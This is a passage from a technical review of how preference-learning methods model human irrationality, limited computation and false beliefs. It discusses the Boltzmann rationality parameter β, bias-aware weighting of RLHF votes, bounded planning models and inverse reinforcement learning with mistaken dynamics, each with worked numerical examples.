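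Assuming too high a β hurt the learner more than assuming too low a β. If the diner's single order of B was a mistake, for example, a learner with β = 3 is now almost certain of something false, while a learner with β = 0.1 has barely moved from its prior. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most exp(−β·d), where d is the reward she gave up, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

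They also argue that a low β is safe when the person makes no mistakes, because the true reward is then still a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof drops the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, which also depends on the reward, and the claim is not true in general. If the diner prefers A by 1 and always orders it, a gap of 2 makes her orders more probable than the true gap does. A low β can still be safe in practice, since the learner would infer from her orders that she prefers A at any positive β.

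In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different learner. Their method infers a probability distribution over the expert's action values and derives the rewards from it. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each type of expert under each of the four assumed values, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that the expert was less rational than she was. Overall, slightly underestimating rationality appeared safer than overestimating it, though the effect of a mismatch also depended on the amount of data.

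This supports choosing a lower β when the right value is uncertain, at least with few demonstrations. But the experts were simulated and followed the noisy-choice formula exactly, so the test doesn't cover people who make systematic mistakes. It also used only grid worlds and one algorithm. The score measured how closely the learner matched the expert's probability of taking the best action, which a learner can match without recovering the right rewards. Bajgar and colleagues gave their method the correct β in their other experiments and left inferring it to future work.

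### When the mistakes have a pattern

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some discounted later rewards steeply, some attended mainly to the most intense moment of a path, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All of them also chose with β = 1, so the default value matched their noise exactly. The fitted value still led to lower regret than the default for the first two biases. The β that works best for inference can therefore differ from the person's actual level of noise, because it can partly make up for errors that the model leaves out.

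Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimist varied widely from one reward function to another, so a value measured on the calibration tasks didn't carry over to the new one. Even for short-sightedness, a steady β and a close fit didn't guarantee that the learner could identify the reward. When each step of delay cut a reward to a tenth of its value, the noisy-choice model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, but about equally well with many different rewards. A learner that knew the true bias did better than one that fitted β.

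Seven people then took part in a user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions, and the learner estimated β from four of the reward functions before inferring the fifth. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost optimally.

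The experiment used seven people and one deliberately awkward interface, so it can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Calibration also assumes that one can "incept" a reward into someone's head, as Ghosal and colleagues put it. A person following assigned points may make different mistakes from one working out what she wants, and the measured β would then be wrong for the preferences the learner is meant to infer.

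### Which question to ask next

A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, first to predict which question will be informative and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had the learner choose the question with the largest expected information gain. To calculate this gain, the learner finds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs before and after each possible answer, then averages the divergences, weighting each by the answer's predicted probability.

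In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations are most informative when the person is highly rational, because she chooses from every possible path. When she is very noisy, she may well pick a path that is about equally likely under many different rewards. A comparison offers only two paths, and the learner can choose two that distinguish between the rewards that are still plausible.

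Experiments tested whether β matters more for choosing questions or for interpreting answers by giving the learner either correct values or the default of 1 at each stage. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. The right values were especially important for choosing questions in this test, because the default undervalued comparisons. In another test, where the default was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, the values used to interpret answers had a significant effect. In the user study, too, fitting β helped most when the learner chose between demonstrations and comparisons.

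This limits the advice to guess a low β. A low β keeps the learner from overreacting to a mistake, but if β is too low for the kind of feedback people give most reliably, the learner will avoid asking for it.

### A separate β for each comparison

RLHF usually gives every comparison the same β, although people answer some questions much less reliably than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge each comparison. The judge sees the prompt, both responses and the person's choice, and produces a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

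β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

where θ is the score at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A score of 0.3 then gives β = 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One type of question describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated human votes, usually three for the biased answer and one for the correct one. They trained a reward model on these votes, used it to fine-tune a small language model, and measured how often that model gave the correct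 answer.

On the larger set, with 2,900 test questions, the model was right 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning. The results afterwards depended on how β was set:

| Biased votes for each correct vote | Correct answers, β = 1 throughout | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased votes outnumbered the others three to one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a β of 1. This happened because β and reward are confounded. If three votes in four favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(3)/β in its favour, so changing β alters the size of the gap but not its direction. Setting β by the question alone fails for the same reason. When Horter and colleagues tried this on the smaller set, the model got 9.4% right, about the same as with a fixed β.

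The judge's ability to give different βs to opposite answers to the same question makes the difference. Suppose it scores the three biased votes at 0.5 and the correct vote at 0.3. The best fit then puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6, although it lost the vote three to one. This is no longer strictly a choice model, because at that gap the formula gives the correct choice a probability of 92% and the biased choice 47%, which add up to more than 100%. It is better understood as a way of weighting votes by their content.

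The method therefore works only as well as its judge detects bias. On the larger set, it improved on the fixed-β model by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that the judge detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse scores that pointed the wrong way, and by tuning k and θ to separate correct from biased choices.

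Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. However, the language model decides whether a particular choice is such a case. Anyone can check that decision for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but not for a preference for blunt replies over tactful ones, which doesn't. If the language model misclassified that preference as a bias, the choices of people who hold it could count for almost nothing, even if they were the majority, and the reward model would learn the language model's preference instead of theirs.

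### A separate β for each state

People may also be more reliable in some parts of a task than in others. A driver may choose well on familiar roads and badly at a confusing junction. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, so that

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s)·R(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. This makes the confound worse, because the product can now be split differently in every state. If the driver seems indifferent at the junction, she may not care which way she goes, or she may care and be confused.

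Lerner proposes observing several people who share a reward but differ in where they are reliable. If other drivers choose decisively at the junction, the first driver's wavering suggests confusion rather than indifference. But if everyone finds the junction confusing, the data look the same as if nobody cared which way they went. Lerner rules out many such alternatives by assuming that both β and the reward are weighted sums of a few known features, so the answer depends on choosing the right features. The evidence so far is limited to a small grid world, where the method recovered the parameters of simulated choosers. Lerner also planned experiments with data from 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, but did not complete them.

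## How are limits on computation modelled?

Lerner's β(s) can record that a driver chooses less reliably at a confusing junction, but not why. To explain why, a choice model has to describe how she works out which way to go and how far she gets before she runs out of time or patience.

### Can limited thinking still be optimal?

Researchers disagree about what it means to think well with limited computing power. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) applies the idea of an optimum to programs instead of actions. Of the programs a given machine can run, the bounded-optimal one has the highest expected utility in the environments the machine will face. A chess program with ten seconds per move will sometimes play a bad move, but it is still bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same computer with the same time limit.

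Resource rationality applies a similar standard to human minds. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths ask which of the strategies available to a brain gives the best results once the time and effort spent thinking are subtracted. Suppose a customer would need an hour to compare two phone contracts. If she values the hour at €15 and expects the comparison to save her €10, she does best to pick a contract without comparing them.

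The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is good if it fits the environment in which a person uses it, a view known as ecological rationality. On this view, simple rules are more than quick substitutes for a full calculation. Ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate as well as faster, because a complicated rule is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. One of his heuristics, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable cue and moves to the next cue only if they tie.

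A learner should infer different things from the same choice under these views. If a person runs a bounded-optimal program, a single bad choice is weak evidence about her preferences, because the program is optimal only on average. The learner should infer which rewards would make that program the best one for her to run. Under resource rationality, the time she spends thinking is also evidence about her preferences. The customer who picks a contract at random may still prefer one, but she expected to gain less than €15 by working out which.

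A choice made with a heuristic reveals preferences only about the cues the heuristic used. Suppose someone looking for a flat compares rents first, and takes one that is €5 a month cheaper but much further from work. A learner that assumes she weighed everything infers that she hardly minds the journey. But if she stopped at the first difference, as in take-the-best, she didn't consider the journey, so her choice doesn't show how much she minds it.

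Each approach has a drawback for preference learners. A resource-rational analysis depends on the strategies and the penalties for computation that the analyst assumes, and an analyst with enough freedom in choosing these can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. Gigerenzer's approach requires the learner to know which heuristic a person is using. Most of the models below avoid the dispute by specifying a procedure, such as a search that stops early, without requiring that the person stop at the best moment.

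### Choices within δ of the best

The simplest model leaves out the calculation and limits only how bad its result can be. A choice is δ-suboptimal if its reward is at most δ below the best available. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, used this idea in inverse optimisation, which infers what someone is trying to optimise from the solutions she chooses. Their "bounded rationality loss", written here in terms of reward instead of cost, is

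max{R(best) − R(chosen) − δ, 0}

so a shortfall of up to δ doesn't count against a candidate reward function. If δ is unknown, the learner looks for the reward function that explains every observed choice with the smallest δ.

Suppose a commuter pays €4 extra on Monday for a train that saves her 20 minutes, and on Tuesday refuses to pay €3 for the same saving. If she values the 20 minutes at a fixed amount, Monday's choice is optimal only if that amount is at least €4, and Tuesday's only if it is at most €3. At a value of €3.50, each choice is €0.50 worse than the alternative, so €0.50 is the smallest δ that covers both.

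This method is sensitive to a single large mistake. If she presses the wrong button on Wednesday and pays €9, the estimated value of her 20 minutes jumps to €6 and δ rises to €3. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues recommend estimating δ this way only when there are no other sources of error, such as faulty measurements or a missing reward function.

The model also doesn't account for how often a person makes each choice. For the diner who ordered A seven times and B three times, the learner can reach δ = 0 by assigning the dishes equal value. It therefore infers that she is indifferent, as it did under the assumption that she always chose optimally.

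However, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the set of allowed weights is convex, finding the weights and δ is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also point out that what the learner should predict depends on why a choice looks imperfect. The learner should filter out errors in recording the commuter's choices, but if she herself chose imperfectly, it should expect her to do so again.

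### Planning a few steps ahead

A depth-limited planner adds up the rewards she can collect in the next few steps and ignores everything after that. In a predictable world, her action value with h steps of planning is

Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + max Q_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that a leads to, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and Q₀ = 0.

Suppose a walker is one step from a cake worth 3 to her and four steps from a dinner. Taking the cake ends the trip, and she doesn't mind walking. The learner assigns equal probability to the four combinations of how much the dinner is worth to her (10 or 1) and how many steps ahead she plans (2 or 5).

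| Worth of the dinner | Steps she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Walks on to the dinner |
| 10 | 2 | Takes the cake |
| 1 | 5 | Takes the cake |
| 1 | 2 | Takes the cake |

She takes the cake. A learner that assumes full planning lowers the probability that the dinner is worth 10 from 1/2 to 0. A learner that allows for both planning depths is left with three equally likely combinations of depth and dinner value. The dinner is worth 10 in one of them, so that probability falls only to 1/3. The probability that she plans only two steps ahead rises to 2/3.

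The noisy-choice model with β = 1 gives a probability of about 0.1% that the dinner is worth 10, which is almost as low as under full planning. Lowering β to about 0.13 raises this to 1/3. But at that β, the model predicts that she would choose the cake over a dinner worth 10 about 29% of the time, even if the dinner were two steps away. Someone who plans two steps ahead would never do that. Moving the dinner closer is therefore a good way to find out what it is worth to her, since she would then see it at either planning depth.

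A fixed planning horizon models people poorly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. If someone plans five steps ahead and the reward is fifty steps away, every direction looks equally worthless to her, and the model predicts that she will wander. People usually have some idea which way to go, so a more realistic model needs a rough estimate of what lies beyond the horizon.

### Search that stops and resumes

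Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled a person who plans part of the way to a goal, carries out that part and then plans again. She first draws a random search budget, which is the maximum number of situations she will examine. (With their main settings, it averages about 40.) She then searches forward from where she is, and picks the next situation s to examine with probability

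P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s)]/γ)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is her rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal, and γ controls how erratic the search is. When she has used up the budget, she heads for the last situation she picked. She searches again only when she gets there or when something unexpected happens.

This is the noisy-choice formula applied to her search for a plan instead of her actions. Once she has a plan she follows it, so a few steps can be strong evidence of where she is going. The model also explains failures that she can't undo. In one example, an agent in a maze uses its key on the first door between it and a blue gem, when it should first have collected two more keys. It never gets the gem, but the observer can still infer that the agent wanted the gem.

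The inference algorithm keeps many guesses at once, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After each step the person takes, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit that step, and it extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it. It therefore doesn't have to compute the best route to every possible goal in advance.

The noisy-choice learner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison does need those computations. It estimated the action values from a random sample of states, and most of the tasks had too many states for the estimates to converge. They therefore added an "oracle" version, which was given in advance the states the person would visit. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method's top guess was correct, after one quarter and then three quarters of the person's actions.

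| Task | Possible goals | Interrupted search | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 53, then 67 | 33, then 92 | 42, then 86 |
| Collecting gems behind locked doors | 3 | 74, then 74 | 33, then 33 | 44, then 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78, then 91 | 42, then 56 | 73, then 96 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65, then 87 | 5, then 5 | 94, then 100 |

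The ordinary noisy-choice learner did no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks because it couldn't finish its calculations, so the oracle version is a better test of the choice model. Interrupted search did better than the oracle version early on in three of the four tasks, but worse later in all four. Some of the test routes were optimal and the interrupted-search model generated the rest, which should have favoured interrupted search.

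Interrupted search has a clearer advantage in speed. On the gems task, it took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary noisy choice and 7 seconds with the oracle.

Five people also supplied 30 routes each in a pilot test. After three quarters of their actions, interrupted search identified the right goal 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words, so it worked reasonably well even though nobody knew how these people planned. In another pilot, eight people watched ten routes and judged what the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with interrupted search and 0.51 with the oracle version of noisy choice. People changed their minds when the agent turned back, whereas the noisy-choice learner treated the detour as a plausible slip. This is evidence about how people interpret each other's plans, but it comes from only eight people.

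The algorithm also needs a list of possible goals, and it treats each one as final, although people often want something only as a means to something else. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses the need for a list by modelling open-ended goal inference in two steps: observations are used to suggest candidate goals, and Bayesian inference then filters them.

### Inferring the budget along with the reward

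In the walker example, the learner considered two planning depths. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, generalised this to other kinds of computation. Each person has her own probability distribution over budgets, and the probability of an action is an average over them:

P(a | s) = Σ P(budget b) · P(a | s, reward, b)

The learner fits the reward and the budget distribution together by maximising the probability of the observed actions, weighted by any prior on the parameters. Many search methods improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so one run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones. This avoids running a separate search for every budget, which would be slow.

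Jacob and colleagues argue that the noisy-choice model leaves out how hard it is to find a good option. Two mazes may have equally short routes to the same prize, but one may have many more dead ends. If the actions have the same values in both mazes, the noisy-choice model predicts the same behaviour. A budget model can predict that a person will reach the prize in the easy maze but settle for something else in the hard one.

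They tested the method on mazes, a colour-naming game and chess. In the table, the alternative is noisy choice for the mazes and the colour-naming game. For chess, it is a model that adjusts how widely the player searches instead of how long.

| Task | What the models predict | Inferred budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | The next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | The colour the speaker means | 84.0% | 83.9% |
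| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | The colour the speaker means | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | The next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The large difference in the mazes comes from simulated walkers who followed the budget model exactly, with depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the five exits. Some errors were inevitable because the walkers chose partly at random. The noisy-choice model scored below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four directions, so its low score may be partly due to a poor fit.

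A speaker describes one of three colours, and a listener has to pick it out. The colours came from 46,994 rounds that people had played. A literal speaker names the colour, while a more sophisticated one considers how the listener might misunderstand. For example, she may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. The method inferred that the weakest players were purely literal and that better players were sometimes more sophisticated, but this hardly improved its predictions. A purely literal model already got 83.3%.

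In chess, the inferred budget increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. This is good evidence that the budget measures something real, but weaker evidence about preferences, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that all the players wanted to win, and they learned how to value positions from other games before fitting the budgets. Only the simulated mazes tested whether the method could infer a planner's rewards and budget together.

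### Options that are hard to evaluate

A person may also have to spend effort to understand an option before she can choose it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an AI assistant that proposes changes to someone's work, which she can accept or reject. In their model, the probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[gain − ρ·g(d)]))

where the gain is how much better the change would make the work in her eyes, d is the size of the change, g is a function that grows with d, and ρ is how much this difficulty puts her off. Larger changes take more effort to check, so by default she is more inclined to reject them.

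Suppose β = 1. A small software patch has a gain of 1 and a difficulty penalty of 0.5, while a complete rewrite has a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5. She accepts the patch 62% of the time and the rewrite only 12% of the time. A learner that leaves out the penalty would infer that she prefers her old code to the rewrite.

To avoid this error, the assistant has to learn ρ, and it learns most about ρ from proposals she will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, where a change of size d has a gain of d and a difficulty of g(d) = d². She is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the most informative size is about 3, which she accepts only 17% of the time. They prove that if difficulty eventually outgrows the gain, the most informative proposal is always one she is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant that proposes only what she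 is likely to accept may therefore learn little about why she rejects things.

The method has so far been tested only in simulations, where it helped when difficulty was the main obstacle. It also assumes that people reject what they can't check. If someone accepts a long rewrite without reading it, the model would treat her acceptance as evidence that she likes the rewrite very much.

### Fixing the reward and inferring the bounds

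*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the factors behind a person's behaviour into those the analyst specifies and those the learner infers. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward and fixes the rest. An analyst who already knows what a doctor should be trying to achieve can instead fix the reward and infer how the doctor falls short of that goal.

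Their main example, inverse bounded rational control, infers three such factors. Flexibility is how readily the doctor departs from a default action, and it plays the same role as β. Optimism is how far her beliefs about the world lean towards what she would like to be true, and adaptivity is how readily she changes her beliefs. Each factor sets the weight of an information penalty that the model subtracts from her reward. The model is resource-rational because the doctor makes the best choices she can given these penalties.

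Jarrett and colleagues simulated doctors who could keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Half the patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. Each test reduced the doctor's reward by 1, a correct diagnosis added 10 and an incorrect one subtracted 36. An unbiased doctor diagnosed illness after three positive results in a row, when the probability of illness is about 93%. Two biased doctors diagnosed it after two positive results in a row, when the probability is about 84%. One overestimated how much the tests showed, while the other interpreted them correctly but needed less evidence to stop.

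Inverse bounded rational control distinguished these two doctors. Ordinary reward learning, which assumed that both were unbiased, underestimated how much they minded mistakes. It estimated the ratio of the loss from a wrong diagnosis to the gain from a right one as 2.70 for one doctor and 2.60 for the other, when the true ratio was 3.6. The difference between the estimates was well within their uncertainty, so ordinary reward learning attributed the effects of two different bounds to the same preference.

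Jarrett and colleagues then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's disease study, to examine how doctors decide whether to order a brain scan. They report that doctors were much less optimistic with patients who were women, were over 75 or carried a genetic risk factor. The parameter they list is the reciprocal of optimism. Optimism itself, where 0 is neutral, is about 0.26 for all patients and less than 0.002 for each of these groups. In the model, doctors are therefore practically neutral towards all three groups, and the large differences between the groups' listed values mean little.

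These conclusions depend on the reward the analysts chose, which subtracted 1 for a scan and added 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty. If doctors care more about sparing frail patients a scan, the method could misclassify that preference as a bias. Jarrett and colleagues accept that their parameters describe doctors only "as if" they reasoned this way. The method is most useful for preference learning when the reward is known, for instance to measure someone's bounds on one task before inferring her preferences on another.

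### People who are still learning

The models so far treat a person's limits as fixed, but practice can reduce them. When someone is still learning what she likes, what an observer can infer from her depends on how well she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise in two ways.

The observer can identify the person's best option given only a limit on her regret, which is the total reward she would have had from always choosing the best option minus the total she actually got. Her regret after T choices must be at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The observer can then predict that whatever she chose last time is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 + f(T). In a task with several states, the observer copies her last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

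A limit on regret doesn't reveal the rest of her rewards. Suppose she orders dish A every evening. She has no regret if A is worth 1 and every other dish is worth 0, or if all the dishes are equally good. Her choices are the same in both cases, so observing more evenings doesn't help, and any method will remain substantially wrong about her rewards in at least one of them.

The guarantee for recovering her rewards holds if she follows the noisy-choice rule and her estimates improve quickly enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the largest error in her estimates at each choice and assume that the sum of these errors over T choices grows no faster than T^α, for some α below 1. In tasks with several states, they apply the same condition to her action values over the visits to each state.

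Suppose the diner's true gap between A and B is 0.85 and β = 1, but she orders each dish equally often over her first ten dinners because she doesn't know them yet. After that, she orders A 70% of the time. After 100 dinners she will have ordered A 68 times, so the observer estimates the gap as 0.75. After 1,000 dinners the estimate is 0.84, because her early choices are a smaller part of the record.

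The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely chooses. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest choice, so it can take a very long time to learn the value of a dish she orders once a year.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the observer can match a noisy learner's choice probabilities with a total error that grows only as the square root of T, however rare some of her choices are, with one state or several. This remains unproven, and a proof would also give a guarantee for finding her best option. They also leave open whether their bounds are as tight as possible, whether the results hold when the same choice gives a different reward each time, and how much an observer would gain from influencing her choices instead of only watching.

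Both sets of assumptions say that the diner eventually finds out what is best for her. If she settles on A and never tries B, which she would have liked more, an observer that relies on either set will conclude that A is her favourite.

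## How are ignorance and false beliefs modelled?

To learn the preferences of a diner who has never tried dish B, an observer has to consider what she believed when she ordered. Researchers usually assume that she maximises her expected reward according to her own beliefs, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Let b(s) be the probability she gives to the world being in state s. The noisy-choice model then becomes

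P(a | R, b) ∝ exp(β · Σ b(s)·R(s, a))

where the sum runs over states. The learner can't see b, so it averages over all the beliefs she might hold:

P(R | a) ∝ P(R) · Σ P(b | R)·P(a | R, b)

This second sum is over beliefs. Before summing, the learner has a probability for every combination of belief and reward, so it can also infer from the same choice something about what she knows.

### The old café and the new one

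Suppose a woman visits the old café in her street, although a new one has opened nearby. The learner starts with even odds on which café she would prefer and an 80% chance that she knows of the new one, whatever her taste. For simplicity, assume she always goes to her favourite of the cafés she knows.

| She prefers | Knows of the new café | Probability beforehand | Where she goes | Probability after she visits the old café |
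|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Yes | 40% | Old | 2/3 |
| Old | No | 10% | Old | 1/6 |
| New | Yes | 40% | New | 0 |
| New | No | 10% | Old | 1/6 |

A learner that assumes she knows about the new café rules out that she prefers it. If the learner instead allows that she may not have heard of it, it gives a probability of 1/6 that she prefers the new café, and raises the probability that she hasn't heard of it from 1/5 to 1/3.

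If she learns nothing in between, a second visit to the old café changes none of these numbers, because all three remaining combinations predict it with certainty. A learner that instead assumed she knows both cafés and randomly picks the worse one 20% of the time would put the probability that she prefers the new one at 1/5 after one visit and 1/17 after two, and the probability would keep falling with each further visit. The coffee shopper who paid full price every morning misled the noisy-choice learner in the same way.

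Evidence about what she knows is more useful than further visits. If she reads the menu in the new café's window and still walks on to the old one, the learner can rule out a preference for the new café. The result also depends heavily on the prior over her beliefs. If people who would like the new café tend to look out for such places, 95% of them might know of it. The probability that she prefers it would then be about 5% after one visit to the old café, instead of 1/6, and her visits alone can't show which figure is right.

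A person's beliefs change over a series of actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who assumes that each action depends on the person's goal and current belief, that the action changes the world, and that the new state of the world changes her belief. The observer may know less than she does, in which case her actions are evidence about the world as well as her goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines this kind of inference with a model of inconsistent choice. It applies the two to walkers who may not know that a noodle shop has closed.

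### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about what her actions will do. A boat with a tiller turns right when the tiller is pushed left. A beginner who wants to reach a pier on her left may push the tiller left and head for the rocks on her right. A preference-learning algorithm that assumes she understands tillers will infer that she wanted to go to the rocks.

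Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled such a person by changing the dynamics, which are the rules for how likely each state is to follow an action. In place of the real dynamics they put the ones she believes in, T:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the action values in the next state, and γ gives later rewards less weight. She then applies the noisy-choice rule to these action values, so her behaviour is close to optimal for the world as she imagines it.

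A single push of the tiller to the left has two possible explanations. She may want the pier and think the tiller works like a steering wheel, or she may understand the tiller and want the rocks. Reddy and colleagues therefore learn T first, from tasks whose reward they already know. If someone tells the beginner to steer for a buoy on her left and she pushes left, the learner can infer that she thinks the tiller works like a steering wheel, and it can use this later when her goal is unknown. The learner picks the T that makes her pushes most probable. It can't fit T to what happened after each push, as it would for the real dynamics, because the outcome she expected may never have occurred.

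One known task isn't enough to learn T. If the beginner always steers for the same buoy, a learner can explain her actions with a T in which everything she does leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to use many tasks, since the same T then has to explain journeys to different places. The other is a prior that limits the outcomes she can expect to those that some action could really produce.

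They tested this on simulated users of a seven-by-seven grid whose controls were scrambled, so that the "left" button might move them down. The learner recovered the users' beliefs more accurately when it saw more tasks. The prior helped when the scrambling was the same on every square, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied between squares.

In a further simulation, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the right rewards under the assumption that the user understood the controls. It found accurate rewards when it used the learned T instead. Estimating the reward and the dynamics at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than learning T first.

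Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their play made most sense under a version of the physics that ran more slowly than the real game. To help them, Reddy and colleagues used a program that worked out, after each key press, where the player would expect the craft to go under the slower physics. It then chose the action that came closest to taking the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

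This shows that the fitted model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slow. The program also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which makes landing easier for anyone with slow reactions. Nobody knew what the players believed, and the study didn't test whether the method could recover a person's unknown rewards.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later inferred the reward and T together, without using tasks whose reward was known. Their prior gives higher probability to a candidate T that better predicts what actually happened, and a parameter λ sets how strongly. They explain that without some such restriction, a learner can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs.

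Suppose someone pays €2 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning €1,000. The ticket is worth €1 on average. She may enjoy the draw enough to pay the extra €1 for it, or she may care only about the money and think her chance is at least one in 500. A large λ favours the first explanation, whether or not it is true. Wei and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones at simulated control tasks, but a learner can perform such a task well without finding the demonstrator's reward.

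### Choosers who see only part of the state

The beginner in the boat can see where she is, but in fog she would have to estimate her position from her own actions and the little she could see. Inverse rational control infers both the reward and the beliefs of a chooser in this situation. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a version for studying animals, where the experimenter can see the true state and what the animal does, but not what it perceives or believes.

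In the model, the animal updates its belief with Bayes' rule after each action a and each perception o:

b_new(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a)·b(s)

The sum is the animal's prediction of where its action has taken it, based on its own idea of the dynamics. The factor in front of the sum corrects this prediction using what the animal has just perceived. The animal then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Kwon and colleagues call this behaviour "rational but not optimal", because the animal reasons well from a model of the world that may be wrong.

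Testing each possible combination of reward and dynamics would mean solving a new planning problem. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by training a single set of neural networks, which take the combination as an input, to act well across the whole range. The learner then repeats two steps. It uses its current estimate of the reward and dynamics to sample what the animal might have perceived and believed, then adjusts the estimate to make the animal's behaviour more probable on average over those samples.

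The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents in a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies". Those agents reasoned as the model assumes, so the test shows that the fitting procedure works, but not that animals think this way. Kwon and colleagues planned to study real animals next. Their model also assumes that the animal draws the right conclusions from its own picture of the world. Jarrett and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the learner infer a bias in how the agent updates its beliefs, as with the simulated doctor who overestimated how informative a test was.

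### When uncertainty makes preferences easier to see

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people's decisions can reveal more about their preferences when the right answer is uncertain. In the cases described so far, gaps in the chooser's knowledge only made her preferences harder to infer.

They consider a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. (Any such pair of losses can be rescaled to add up to one.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c·(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)·q from not treating, so she should treat whenever q is at least c.

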